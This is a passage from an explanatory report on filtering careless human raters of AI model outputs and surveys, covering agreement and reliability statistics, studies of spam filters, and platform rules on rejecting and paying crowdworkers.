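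Many of the raters who failed may have done nothing wrong. Of the 84 who failed the comparison of good and bad translations, only 21 had contributed more than 3,000 ratings. Most of the others had stopped early, leaving too few ratings for the test to detect a difference. Ahsan and colleagues also waived this test for Kashmiri, Sindhi and Dogri. Machine translation into these languages is so poor that the supposedly good translations were hardly better than the bad ones, so a careful rater who scored them accurately would have failed.

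Only eight raters failed the repeat test, but this does not show that the rest were consistent. The test compared each rater's average score between the first and second showing. Someone scoring at random will score some repeats too high and others too low, so their average change will be close to zero. At the usual 0.05 threshold, they would pass about 95% of the time. Measuring the size of each change regardless of its direction would catch such raters. The two tests also treat missing evidence in opposite ways, since a rater with very few ratings will usually pass the consistency test and fail the test for telling good from bad.

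## Whether filtering makes ratings more reliable

A filter can increase agreement among the remaining raters, which is how requesters often judge it, without making the ratings any better. Even a real improvement can be too small to justify discarding the ratings that the filter removes.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It depends heavily on how common each answer is. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

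alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two scores would differ if drawn at random from all the scores, regardless of output. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers usually square the differences, so a 1 against a 5 counts as much worse than a 4 against a 5.

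Suppose two raters mark ten answers as acceptable or unacceptable and disagree about two of them:

| Both chose "acceptable" | Both chose "unacceptable" | Disagreed | Percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

In the second row, the two raters never found fault with the same answer, so there is no evidence that they noticed the same problems, but both may have been careful and simply had ten good answers to rate. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in language models that judge other models' answers, reports percent agreement alongside alpha because alpha is unreliable when nearly all the scores are the same.

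The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = signal variance ÷ (signal variance + error variance)

Signal variance measures how much the outputs' long-run average scores differ, and error variance measures how far individual scores scatter around those averages. If the two are equal, the ICC is 0.50. If a requester then replaces the weakest models and the signal variance halves, the ICC falls to 0.33, even though the raters are just as careful.

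All three statistics describe scores for single outputs, but requesters often care more about which model is best overall. Suppose model A's outputs deserve 0.2 points more than model B's on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If one rater scores one output from each model, A scores higher 56% of the time. With 100 independent ratings of each model, A has the higher average 92% of the time, and with 1,000 it practically always does. Raters can therefore disagree about most outputs and still produce a stable ranking, as Ji and colleagues' chatbot ratings did across two runs. Conversely, raters may agree on which answers are bad, but if two models give equally many bad answers, chance will determine their order.

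If 10% of the ratings of models A and B were random, A would still be rated higher than B 90% of the time with 100 ratings per model, compared with 92% without the random ratings.

Bad ratings more easily change the ranking of closely matched models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a simulation using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two of the three models studied by five places. Random votes spread evenly over all models would not change their expected order, so shifts this large suggest that the models had similar scores or that the random votes fell mainly on the three being studied.

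Excluding votes can also change a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes can be enough if they are chosen for their effect on the ranking. A filter that excludes 10% of votes doesn't choose them this way, but it removes more than 3,000 times as many. A requester comparing close models should therefore check whether their order is the same without the filter.

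### How much a weak filter recovers

In the imaginary pool from earlier, 10% of submissions are careless, and a check flags 30% of the careless ones and 8% of the careful ones. We assume that signal and error variance are equal among careful raters, so a single careful rater's reliability is 0.50. We also assume that careless raters answer at random, with the same mean and variance as careful raters.

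Two raters' scores for an output are related only if both raters are careful, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Reliability therefore falls to 0.81 × 0.50 = 0.405. After filtering, 92.2% of the remaining raters are careful, and reliability rises to 0.922² × 0.50 = 0.425.

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of the error. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is

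k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

| | One rater | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Careful raters only | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 10% careless, no filter | 0.405 | 0.773 |
| 10% careless, after the filter | 0.425 | 0.787 |

When each score is the average of five ratings, the filter recovers about a quarter of the reliability lost to careless raters and discards a tenth of the data.

The last row assumes that the requester pays for replacements. Without them, about 4.5 raters per output remain and reliability is about 0.769, slightly worse than with no filter. With replacements, the requester has to buy about 5.6 ratings per output to keep five. Keeping all 5.6 would give a reliability of 0.791, so the requester would do better to buy the extra ratings without filtering.

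A better filter would be worth its cost. One that removed 80% of careless raters and 5% of careful ones would raise the reliability of five-rater averages to 0.820, compared with 0.795 from keeping every rating bought. The weak filter would also be worth its cost if 40% of raters were careless, giving a reliability of 0.585, compared with 0.569 from keeping every rating.

The loss of reliability also depends on how careless raters behave. If the careless 10% gave every output the average score instead of clicking at random, a single rater's reliability would fall only to 0.45. Rating-variance filters catch raters who give every output the same score but miss those who click at random, even though random clicking lowers reliability more.

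### Filters that change the result

A spread filter removes careful raters who score the answers equally, whereas the calculation above assumes that the filter removes careful raters regardless of their opinions. Suppose 100 careful raters each score one answer from model A and one from model B. Fifty give both the same score, 30 prefer A and 20 prefer B, so A leads by 10 percentage points. A filter that excludes submissions with zero spread removes the 50 ties. Of the remaining 50 raters, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, so A's lead doubles to 20 points.

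A still wins, but the larger lead can mislead a requester who compares it with other models' leads. Suppose that for models C and D, only 10 of 100 raters give equal scores, 52 prefer C and 38 prefer D. C's lead is 14 points before filtering and 15.6 after. The gap between C and D is larger than the gap between A and B in the full data, but smaller in the filtered data.

Filters can also bias averages. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compares groups of Mechanical Turk workers who met different entry requirements. One lightly screened group worked fastest, agreed with one another much less than the other groups did and rated the images as much more realistic. Removing this group would correct an upward bias if its high scores came from inattention. But people who are easily satisfied may also work quickly, so agreement and speed alone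 cannot show whether a filter is removing them or inattentive workers.

### Choosing raters who agree

Some filters remove raters who disagree with the others, which raises agreement even when those raters were careful. Suppose ten careful people judge a chatbot's joke, and seven find it harmless and three find it harmful. Of all possible pairs of raters, 53% agree. Removing the three raises agreement to 100% and lowers the share who find the joke harmful from 30% to zero.

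Yu and colleagues filtered their judgments of tweets in repeated rounds, using a competence score for each worker from MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often a person gives the right answer rather than guessing. The judgments they kept had an alpha of 0.68. A new group of workers doing the same task would probably agree less.

*Auto-Features* (2026), a project on recognising car features in advertisements, used a language model as the reference. The team removed two of the 44 annotators, whose work disagreed with the model's, and replaced their 30 records with the model's own answers. This substitution was bound to raise agreement between humans and the model, which went from 0.687 to 0.693. Agreement among humans did not change. The records themselves gave better evidence for the exclusions. One linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel, which looks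 like a misunderstanding of the task rather than a minority opinion.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters remove careless raters or sincere dissenters. They needed datasets that kept the scores of people the original researchers had identified as spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable.

One dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). All 123 raters judged every conversation, and the researchers identified 19 of the raters as low quality. The other dataset was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their working lives. The survey's team had labelled 40 of them as spammers.

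Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by their average agreement with others, their MACE competence, and their score from CrowdTruth, which penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They removed more and more of the lowest-ranked raters and compared the remaining raters' average scores with those of the raters not labelled as spammers. Once they had removed more than about 5% of raters, every method moved the averages further from that target. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion the most.

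Removing a rater makes spammer classification more accurate only if that rater is more likely than not to be a spammer. On DICES-350, the first raters removed by agreement and by MACE met this standard. Both methods did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters, or about two to five people. On the worker survey, no method did better than removing nobody.

Most of the labelled spammers gave answers that resembled other raters' answers. The ones who stood out gave nearly constant answers, whereas many filters are designed to detect random answers. In a simulation, Fleisig and colleagues added raters who always gave the most common answer. Filters based on agreement failed to catch them because they often agreed with the majority.

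The finding about constant answers is partly circular. Aroyo and colleagues identified low-quality raters partly by looking for people who gave every conversation the same answer, so some of the raters labelled as spammers were bound to have constant answers. Any raters they missed who clicked at random would count as careful in the test. The evidence that heavy filtering distorts opinions is stronger, although it also relies on these spammer labels.

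Keeping every rater doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for estimating the opinions of different groups separately. In its simulations, the estimates of a minority's opinion became less accurate as the share of spam rose, and smaller minorities needed more raters per item. A few random answers can easily outweigh those of a small group. Requesters who want to preserve minority views therefore need a way to remove careless raters without relying on agreement between raters, such as the manual review Rastogi and colleagues used for image safety ratings.

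### Agreement on the wrong thing

Even careful raters who agree may not be measuring what the requester intended. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) showed how this happens. Six pairs of researchers started from the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and each pair wrote its own instructions for rating chatbot replies on these qualities. The members of each pair rated 50 replies separately, compared scores, discussed their disagreements and tried again, aiming for an average kappa of 0.7.

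The first two pairs could rate the same 50 replies repeatedly, and both reached the target. But members of a pair agreed with each other more than with members of the other pair, especially on information content, which the two pairs had defined differently. One pair judged how specific a reply was, while the other looked at how many sentences it had and whether it was factually correct.

Lee and colleagues then gave the instructions to Mechanical Turk workers. They admitted only workers whose ratings on a pilot task agreed with the researchers' at an average kappa above 0.7. In the main task, workers following the same instructions agreed with one another at only 0.09 to 0.58, depending on the instructions and the quality they were rating.

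Some drop in agreement after the pilot was to be expected. If two workers' scores each correlate at 0.7 with a researcher's and their errors are independent, the workers' scores will correlate with each other at only about 0.49. Some workers also probably passed the pilot by luck. But most of the measured correlations were well below 0.49, so high agreement on a pilot does not reliably predict agreement later.

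### Surveys before and after filtering

Survey researchers have measured the effects of filtering on much larger samples. In a second study published with their 2020 experiment, Goldammer and colleagues analysed 8,838 Swiss conscripts' answers about their platoon leaders, the army and themselves. They flagged people who answered too fast, answered related questions inconsistently, or had an overall pattern of answers far from the rest of the sample. They left out rating spread because it did badly in the experiment. They classed 2,941 people (33%) as careless.

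| Ratings of platoon leaders | Everyone | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.59 | 3.67 |
| Agreement within platoons | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Reliability of one conscript's rating (ICC) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of a platoon's average rating | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Filtering raised agreement within platoons, which the researchers measured by comparing the scatter of scores with the scatter that random answering would produce. However, a single conscript's rating was no better at distinguishing one leader from another. Averages became less reliable because the filter reduced the typical platoon from about 17 raters to 12, and a requester who checked only agreement would have missed this drop in reliability.

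Filtering also raises agreement partly because it removes people whose answers are unusual, which reduces scatter whether or not they were careless. An unusual pattern of answers was the most common reason for a flag and applied to 1,740 people. At the threshold used, this measure would flag about 440 people in a sample this size even if everyone answered carefully and the scores were normally distributed.

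Platoons with more members flagged as careless rated their leaders lower (a correlation of −0.40). Goldammer and colleagues attribute this to careless answers falling closer to the middle of the scale, which was below the average careful rating. That is plausible, but conscripts with a bad leader may also have had good reason to give unusual answers. If so, the filter removed some sincere criticism and made the leaders look better than they were.

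In a 2026 study that measured both validity and reliability, Ertuna and colleagues surveyed 1,112 students in Turkey about their awareness of sustainable development. Of these, 126 failed an instructed item. Excluding them raised Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, from 0.891 to 0.918. Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.

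The improvement came from the two parts of the questionnaire that included reverse-worded statements, which a person aware of the issue should disagree with. Cronbach's alpha rose from 0.697 to 0.770 in one and from 0.784 to 0.843 in the other. It hardly changed in the third part (0.843 and 0.838), where all the statements were worded in the same direction. Of the 126 students who failed the instructed item, 122 had chosen "agree" or "strongly agree". Agreeing with every statement produces consistent answers unless some statements are reversed. Most rating forms for model outputs have no reversed questions, so a similar filter might show little benefit on them even if it removed the right people.

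To assess validity, Ertuna and colleagues correlated awareness scores with two related attitudes. After filtering, the correlation with social responsibility rose from 0.351 to 0.376, and the correlation with a felt duty to volunteer from 0.288 to 0.321. They report that neither change was statistically significant, but their test treated the full and filtered samples as two separate groups of people, which makes real changes hard to detect. Removing 126 students at random would typically shift these correlations by only about 0.01, so the gains are probably real, though small.

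A stricter filter, which also excluded 29 students with very long runs of identical answers or inconsistent ones, brought the correlation with social responsibility back down to 0.348. One possible explanation is that people who give high scores to everything create a correlation between any two questionnaires, so removing them lowers it. In that case, the lower figure would be more accurate. A change in a validity correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the correct value.

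### Ratings of model outputs before and after filtering

Naderi and Cutler compared the submissions that passed their filters with those that failed in their five-day speech test. Average scores from the submissions that passed were much more consistent from day to day, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.719, compared with 0.286 for those that failed. For the clip of known quality alone, the ICCs were 0.705 and 0.063.

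These gaps exaggerate the effect of filtering. About 89% of submissions passed, so the failed group's averages came from roughly an eighth as many ratings. If day-to-day error shrinks in proportion to the number of ratings, a group that small would have an ICC of only about 0.25 even if its raters were just as careful. Correlations between days suggest that the failed ratings were somewhat worse, since they correlated at 0.893 rather than the roughly 0.95 expected if only group size differed. Naderi and Cutler warn that the unequal group sizes prevent firm conclusions. A requester would also want to compare the filtered ratings with the full set, since those are the two realistic options.

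Maniati, Vioni and colleagues (2022), in *SOMOS*, released both full and filtered versions of a large set of speech ratings. On Mechanical Turk, 987 workers in the United States, Britain and Canada scored the naturalness of clips from 200 speech systems. Each page had 20 synthetic clips, one human recording and one clip in which the voice told the listener which score to choose. The filtered version leaves out any page that failed at least one of four checks:

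| Reason for excluding a page | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer to the instructed clip | 7.8% |
| Human recording scored 1 or 2 | 9.7% |
| Same score for every clip except the instructed one | 3.4% |
| Synthetic clips averaged higher than the human recording, or less than about 0.1 below it | 36.4% |
| Any of these | 40.2% |

The third check, a spread filter, has no effect on the filtered version. If a worker gives every clip the same score, the synthetic clips' average equals the human recording's score, so the page also fails the fourth check.

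The fourth check accounts for most of the exclusions and is the hardest to defend. A worker who scores the human recording 4 and gives the synthetic clips an average of 3.95 may have heard little difference. Excluding such pages guarantees that human speech will look better than synthetic speech, so nobody could use the filtered ratings to test whether the systems sound as good as people.

An experienced linguist also rated about 100 pages, covering all 200 systems. The rank correlation between the linguist's and the crowd's average scores was 0.85 for the American workers and 0.88 for the British ones, although half of the American pages failed a check. With all the ratings combined and unfiltered, it was 0.90, which left little room for improvement. Maniati and colleagues don't report the correlation for the filtered ratings, so we can't tell whether filtering brought them closer to the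 linguist's.

The researchers trained three automatic predictors of speech quality on both the full and filtered versions of the ratings. One predictor's correlation with human scores for individual clips rose from 0.262 on the full version to 0.397 on the filtered one. But the researchers seem to have tested each predictor on ratings from the version it was trained on, so the higher correlation would show only that the filtered ratings were easier to predict, not that they were more accurate. The squared errors also grew for all three predictors, perhaps because the filtered scores were more spread out.

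In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) report the clearest case of a filter improving a ranking. They collected Mechanical Turk ratings of the same clips from three speech systems under different entry rules. Under the strictest rule, workers first listened to ten pairs of clips, each with a human recording and a synthetic version, and picked the more natural clip in each pair. Only 29 of 90 workers picked the human recording at least eight times.

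| Who could take part | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Workers with a strong platform record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Workers who passed the listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Among workers who passed the test, Tacotron2 overtook FastSpeech2 in the ratings, and the differences between all three systems were statistically significant. The test is slightly biased towards this result because four of its ten pairs used FastSpeech2 and only three used Tacotron2. A worker who always recognised FastSpeech2 as synthetic but guessed on the other pairs would pass 34% of the time, compared with 23% for a worker who always recognised only Tacotron2.

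However, three groups who had not taken the listening test also preferred Tacotron2: British workers on Mechanical Turk, American raters on Prolific and, by a slight margin, students at the researchers' university. Since these groups independently ranked the systems in the same order, the test probably did select people who could hear the difference.

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) also compares results before and after filtering. Sixty workers looked at pairs of images made by the model DALL-E and estimated the probability that people would prefer the first to the second, and then the second to the first. The filter removed anyone whose two estimates added up to more than 1.1 for any pair, which left 29 workers. The average preferences became stronger, but they had all pointed the expected way before filtering, so the conclusions did not change. The example with tied scores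 shows that a larger difference is not necessarily more accurate.

Other filters have made little difference. In *LC-Score* (2023), 26 Mechanical Turk workers judged how hard texts were to understand. Removing the workers who agreed least with others did not raise split-half reliability (the correlation between scores from two halves of the judgments), no matter how many workers were removed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether crowdworkers disagreed more on items where language models also disagreed. The strength of this relationship was 0.339 for all 165 participants and 0.343 without the straightliners. Even the strictest version of the analysis dropped only nine people, so it could hardly have changed the result much.

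No published study appears to have tested a length check or a rating-variance filter on its own by comparing ratings of model outputs with and without it. The test would need an independent standard, such as ratings from a second panel known to be careful. It should also compare the filtered ratings with random subsets of the same size, because removing any ratings makes averages noisier.

A researcher could already run much of this test for a spread filter on DICES-350. The released data include ratings from the 19 low-quality raters, each rater judged all 350 conversations, and a safety expert labelled every conversation. The expert's labels are an imperfect standard, because careful raters may sincerely disagree with the expert about what is safe.

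## Approving, rejecting and the rater's record

A flag can be accurate enough to justify excluding a submission from the data but not refusing to pay for it. If a requester wrongly excludes a careful submission, they lose one data point and can buy another. But a wrongful rejection denies the rater their pay and damages the record that gives them access to other tasks.

In the imagined pool of 1,000 submissions, the check flagged 102, of which 72 were careful. If the fee is $2 per submission, rejecting all 102 saves the requester $204, but careful raters earned $144 of that. Paying for all 102 spends $60 on careless work, or 3% of a $2,000 budget. The requester also pays $140 to the 70 careless raters the check missed, whether or not the flagged submissions are rejected.

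A rejection can hurt a rater more by lowering their approval rate than by denying them the fee. Many requesters on Mechanical Turk admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 99%, so a worker needed 99 approvals to make up for each rejection. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, roughly estimated from workers' accounts that a task took 140 seconds on average. At that pace, 99 approvals take almost four hours. A worker with 50 submissions rejected by a faulty script would need 4,950 approvals, or over 190 hours of work.

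Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when illness made working from home necessary, and relied on it as a full-time job. Workers in that position lose part of their income when they lose access to the better tasks.

### Approval on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk paid workers once a requester approved their work. Requesters had up to 30 days to decide, but could set a shorter deadline after which the platform approved the work automatically. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised them to keep this deadline short and to reject only workers who clearly made no effort, not those who made a mistake or misunderstood unclear instructions. Requesters could reverse a rejection within 30 days of the submission.

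Amazon let requesters decide whether to approve or reject work. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a worker who disagreed with a rejection could contact the requester, who might not check messages every day. TurkerView, an outside website, added a dispute system to help workers get rejections overturned.

Some rejections came from study setup errors. TurkPrime, a service for running studies on Mechanical Turk that later became CloudResearch, could approve or reject submissions automatically based on the completion code each worker entered. CloudResearch's *New Safety Feature* describes how requesters who set up a study incorrectly rejected many workers at once, then had to deal with complaints and often reverse the rejections. The company kept automatic approval for correct codes but required a person to confirm each rejection. This is a sensible compromise because a mistaken approval costs the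 requester only one fee.

### What Prolific and Connect allow

CloudResearch now runs its own platform, Connect. The table compares the rules in Prolific's *Who should I reject?* and CloudResearch's *Manage Participants*, and gives Prolific's deadline for automatic approval.

| | Prolific | Connect |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | Grounds for rejection if it shows clear low effort and the task stated what it required | Not listed, but nonsensical or irrelevant text is |
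| Uniform ratings | Not listed | Listed |
| Speed | Only if the time is 3 standard deviations below the mean | Not listed |
| Failed attention checks | One failure in a study under five minutes, several in a longer one | Listed |
| Unusable data from a rater who made an effort | Pay, then exclude | Pay, then exclude |
| Automatic approval | After 21 days | After 14 days |

On Prolific, a single flag from the script described at the start would rarely justify a rejection. A reason shorter than 50 characters could be grounds for rejection only if the instructions had made clear that the rater should write more. Low spread in a rater's scores would not be enough. Prolific also tells requesters to pay people whose accuracy on some internal measure falls below "an arbitrary threshold". This rule probably protects raters who fail gold items, such as the 76% of Prolific raters in the hotel study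 who missed at least one of two obvious errors.

Connect's rule on uniform ratings is narrower than it looks. *Should I Reject This Participant?*, CloudResearch's advice to researchers by Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, accepts straightlining as grounds for rejection only where identical answers are implausible, for example because some statements contradict others. Five equal scores for five good model outputs would not meet that standard. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig also advise against rejecting someone who leaves one text box blank but otherwise provides good data, and against judging participants on speed alone.

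One slow rater can make it impossible to reject anyone for speed under Prolific's rule, which sets the cutoff three standard deviations below the mean completion time. Suppose 100 raters take six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. The cutoff is three minutes, so a requester could reject someone who finished in two. If one of the 100 leaves the page open and takes half an hour instead, the standard deviation rises to about 2.6 minutes and the cutoff falls below zero.

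Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?*, written for participants, describes a different test, based on how far a participant's time falls below the study's median. This test is more practical because one very slow rater hardly changes the median, but Prolific does not give the cutoff. The page also mentions automatic rejections for exceptional speed, which Prolific's support team can overturn.

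Prolific's guidance on bulk rejection is also inconsistent. According to *How do I reject or return a submission?*, requesters must reject submissions one at a time, but *Reviewing submissions* lists an article on "Bulk rejecting exceptionally fast submissions", and requesters can also send rejections by script. The limit on rejections per study is probably a better safeguard, because a requester who wants to exceed it must send Prolific the answers in question.

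Connect caps rejections at 20% unless the requester contacts support. Under that cap, the team in the German translation study would have needed outside review before refusing to pay about four-fifths of its raters. A requester could still reject all 102 flagged submissions in the imagined pool without review, since they make up only 10% of it.

Both platforms also keep records of raters. CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings* gives the example of a participant with five rejections in 500 projects, who would have a 99% rating. Requesters can use the rating to decide who may take part, but participants cannot see it. CloudResearch's *July 2025 Participant Newsletter* warned participants that the effect of each rejection on their account might change, so raters on Connect cannot easily tell how much a rejection has affected them. Prolific says that a participant's acceptance rate influences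 which studies the platform shows them.

### Why approval rates became less informative

An approval rate is useful only if requesters reject careless work. Among requesters who used CloudResearch to run studies on Mechanical Turk, 49% had never rejected a submission and another 38% had rejected fewer than 1%. Across 40 million tasks, requesters rejected 0.5% of survey responses, although researchers commonly judge 8% to 12% of responses to be poor.

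Requesters have several reasons not to reject work. Many university ethics boards forbid them to withhold payment, checking the data takes time, and they may worry about punishing someone who worked in good faith. Rejecting careless work also mainly helps other requesters, while the requester who rejects it has to handle any complaint.

To see what this does to approval rates, suppose 10% of submissions are careless and always come from the same people. If requesters reject 0.5% of all submissions and never reject a careful one, careless workers have 5% of their work rejected and an average approval rate of 95%. If only 29% of the rejected submissions are careless, as in the imagined pool, careless workers average 98.5% and careful workers 99.6%. A 95% minimum then admits nearly everyone. A 99% minimum can still help, but only if workers have long records:

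| Past submissions | Careless workers with at least 99% | Careful workers with at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 13% | Almost all |

Prolific's rejection rate in 2025 was also 0.5%. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* attributes this to earlier screening. The company invites 13% of waiting-list applicants, and 55% of those pass onboarding, so it admits about 7%. This screening may well improve the pool, but Mechanical Turk had the same rejection rate with much weaker entry checks, so a low rate is poor evidence of good work. Prolific's rules also prevent requesters from rejecting much of the data they cannot use.

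CloudResearch tried to build a better reputation system for Mechanical Turk. It gave workers surveys with quality checks, looked for technical signs of fraud, and let requesters bar workers from their future studies without rejecting past work. Workers barred by several requesters came under suspicion even if their approval rates were high. CloudResearch approved about 100,000 workers and blocked about 65,000.

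A preregistered study tested this system by comparing 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and a standard sample of 300 workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate.

| | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay more than $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
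| Admitted looking up answers when told not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

The approved workers did better than the standard sample on every measure in the table, so the system added information beyond a 95% approval rate. However, CloudResearch had used similar checks to sort the workers, so the results show that people who do badly on such checks tend to do badly again. They do not show that the approved workers would rate model outputs more accurately. Blocked workers still passed three of the four attention checks on average, which suggests that many were paying attention at least some of the time.

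In the standard sample, 72% of workers passed all the attention checks, compared with 80% to 90% of workers with similar approval rates in a 2014 study. Too few rejections or a change in who used the platform could explain the decline. In 2018, researchers noticed a surge in poor responses, many apparently from people abroad pretending to be in the United States.

### The work needed to qualify

Requesters often required workers to have both a minimum approval rate and a minimum number of approved tasks, commonly 5,000. Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach that number, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld assumed a 20-hour week, which puts the median at nearly 200 hours, although the paper's abstract calls the work full time. At the platform's median wage of $2.54 an hour, a worker would have earned about $500 in that time, about $900 less than at the US federal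 minimum wage.

To test whether so much experience was necessary, Kummerfeld divided US workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, with about 15 workers in each. In one task, workers marked every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document. In the other, they rated how positive or negative ten short texts were. Kummerfeld compared the answers with existing expert or crowd annotations.

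Workers with approval rates below 99% did consistently worse in both tasks. In the first, fewer than 25% of them reached the standard for good work. Among workers with rates of 99% or more, those with more approved tasks did better in the first task, but the pattern in the second was U-shaped. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could lower the minimum number of approved tasks from 5,000 to 2,500 without a substantial loss of quality.

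The evidence for that particular number is weak. If 9 of 15 workers in a group do well, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%, so the experiment could easily miss a large difference between neighbouring groups. Workers also chose whether to finish. In the first task, 657 opened the page but didn't submit, and more left in the groups that did well. Some experienced workers may have left because they recognised that they would do badly or that the task would take too long.

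The result for approval rates is more convincing because it appeared in both tasks and at several levels of experience. It also fits the calculation above, in which a 95% minimum is nearly useless but a 99% minimum can distinguish careful workers with long records. But even a strict minimum lets in many poor workers. In a follow-up, only 60 of 92 workers with at least a 99% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks did the first task well. In the earlier study of news summaries, 31% of workers with similar records failed an instructed item.

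Requiring a 99% approval rate also makes unfair rejections more harmful, as Kummerfeld acknowledges. Someone with 100 past submissions falls below the minimum after two rejections, while someone with 5,000 can have 50 rejections and still meet it, so a single unfair requester can do the most harm to new workers.

### What workers think of rejection

Huang and colleagues reported the workers' side in a 2023 survey. After studying earlier research and posts on a Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk workers, they posted a questionnaire on the platform for workers in the United States. They accepted workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate, a lower minimum than usual, to include people other requesters might exclude. They paid $2.50 for about ten minutes and collected 207 responses in a week. After reading the written answers, they dropped 59 as spam or incomplete.

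Of the workers surveyed, 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Workers also expressed frustration with unexplained and automatic rejections, though the researchers do not report how many did. The workers judged for themselves what was unfair, and some may have rushed. But when requesters give no reason, workers cannot correct a mistake or contest the decision.

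Rejections can also affect the quality of later work. Of the workers surveyed, 40.1% said a requester's approval rate influenced how much effort they made, and 36.2% said it influenced whether they started a task. Careful workers with good records have the most to lose from a rejection, so a requester known for harsh automatic rejections may attract a worse pool of workers. Kummerfeld's experiment does not test this, because workers chose that task for many other reasons.

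Huang and colleagues recommend explaining every rejection and not rejecting work for speed unless no person could have done it that fast. They also recommend a minimum approval rate of 98%, the median of the figures that workers called reasonable. That would exclude fewer workers than a 99% minimum, but it may not maintain quality, because workers in Kummerfeld's study with rates between 98% and 99% did poorly.

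### Paying for fraud

Edelman and colleagues argue that approving every submission lets dishonest participants keep both their pay and their good reputations, so they continue to cheat other researchers. They report that only 4% of researchers on Mechanical Turk ever rejected more than 5% of submissions. The argument is strong where fraud is obvious, such as gibberish in every text box, but it doesn't justify rejecting everyone who fails a weak check.

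Suppose every requester used the check from the imagined pool and rejected all flagged submissions. Careless raters would have approval rates of about 70% and careful raters about 92%. Approval rates would again distinguish the two groups, which would hardly overlap after a few hundred tasks. But careful raters would lose 8% of their pay, and most would be shut out of any task that required a 95% approval rate. If only one requester did this, the careful raters who happened to work for that requester would look worse than everyone else.

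The next table shows the results of four ways a requester could respond to the 102 flagged submissions, assuming that a human reviewer correctly classifies 90% of careless submissions and 90% of careful ones.

| Response | Careful raters unpaid | Careful raters with a new rejection | Careless raters paid, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all | 72 | 72 | 70 |
| Reject but pay all | 0 | 72 | 100 |
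| Approve all, then exclude | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review all, then reject those judged careless | About 7 | About 7 | 73 |

Connect lets requesters reject work but still pay for it, an option it calls "Reject and Pay", partly for researchers whose ethics boards require them to pay everyone. CloudResearch recommends this over simply approving poor work, because a rejection alerts the company to the participant. The option is useful when the evidence of carelessness is strong but the requester must pay. When the evidence is weak, raters keep their wages, but the rejection still harms their access to future work.

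In this example, human review prevents about 90% of the wrongful rejections and still catches 27 careless raters, only three fewer than rejecting every flagged submission would. But the reviewer needs evidence beyond the flag, because the five equal scores alone give them no more information than the script used.

Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. On Prolific, a rater first contacts the requester and waits seven days for a reply. According to Prolific's *What do I do if my study was rejected?*, the platform can then review the dispute, remove an unfair rejection and sometimes award the fee. On Connect, CloudResearch leaves disputes to the rater and requester. Its *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?* advises raters to message the requester, who can reverse the decision or may allow another attempt. CrowdGen's *How do I avoid work rejection and non payment* directs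 raters to open a ticket with the project team.

Rejections may be unfair even if few raters appeal. A rater has little reason to spend half an hour trying to recover a $2 payment, except to protect their record. They may also lack the evidence to support an appeal, since the requester holds the timing data and knows the thresholds.

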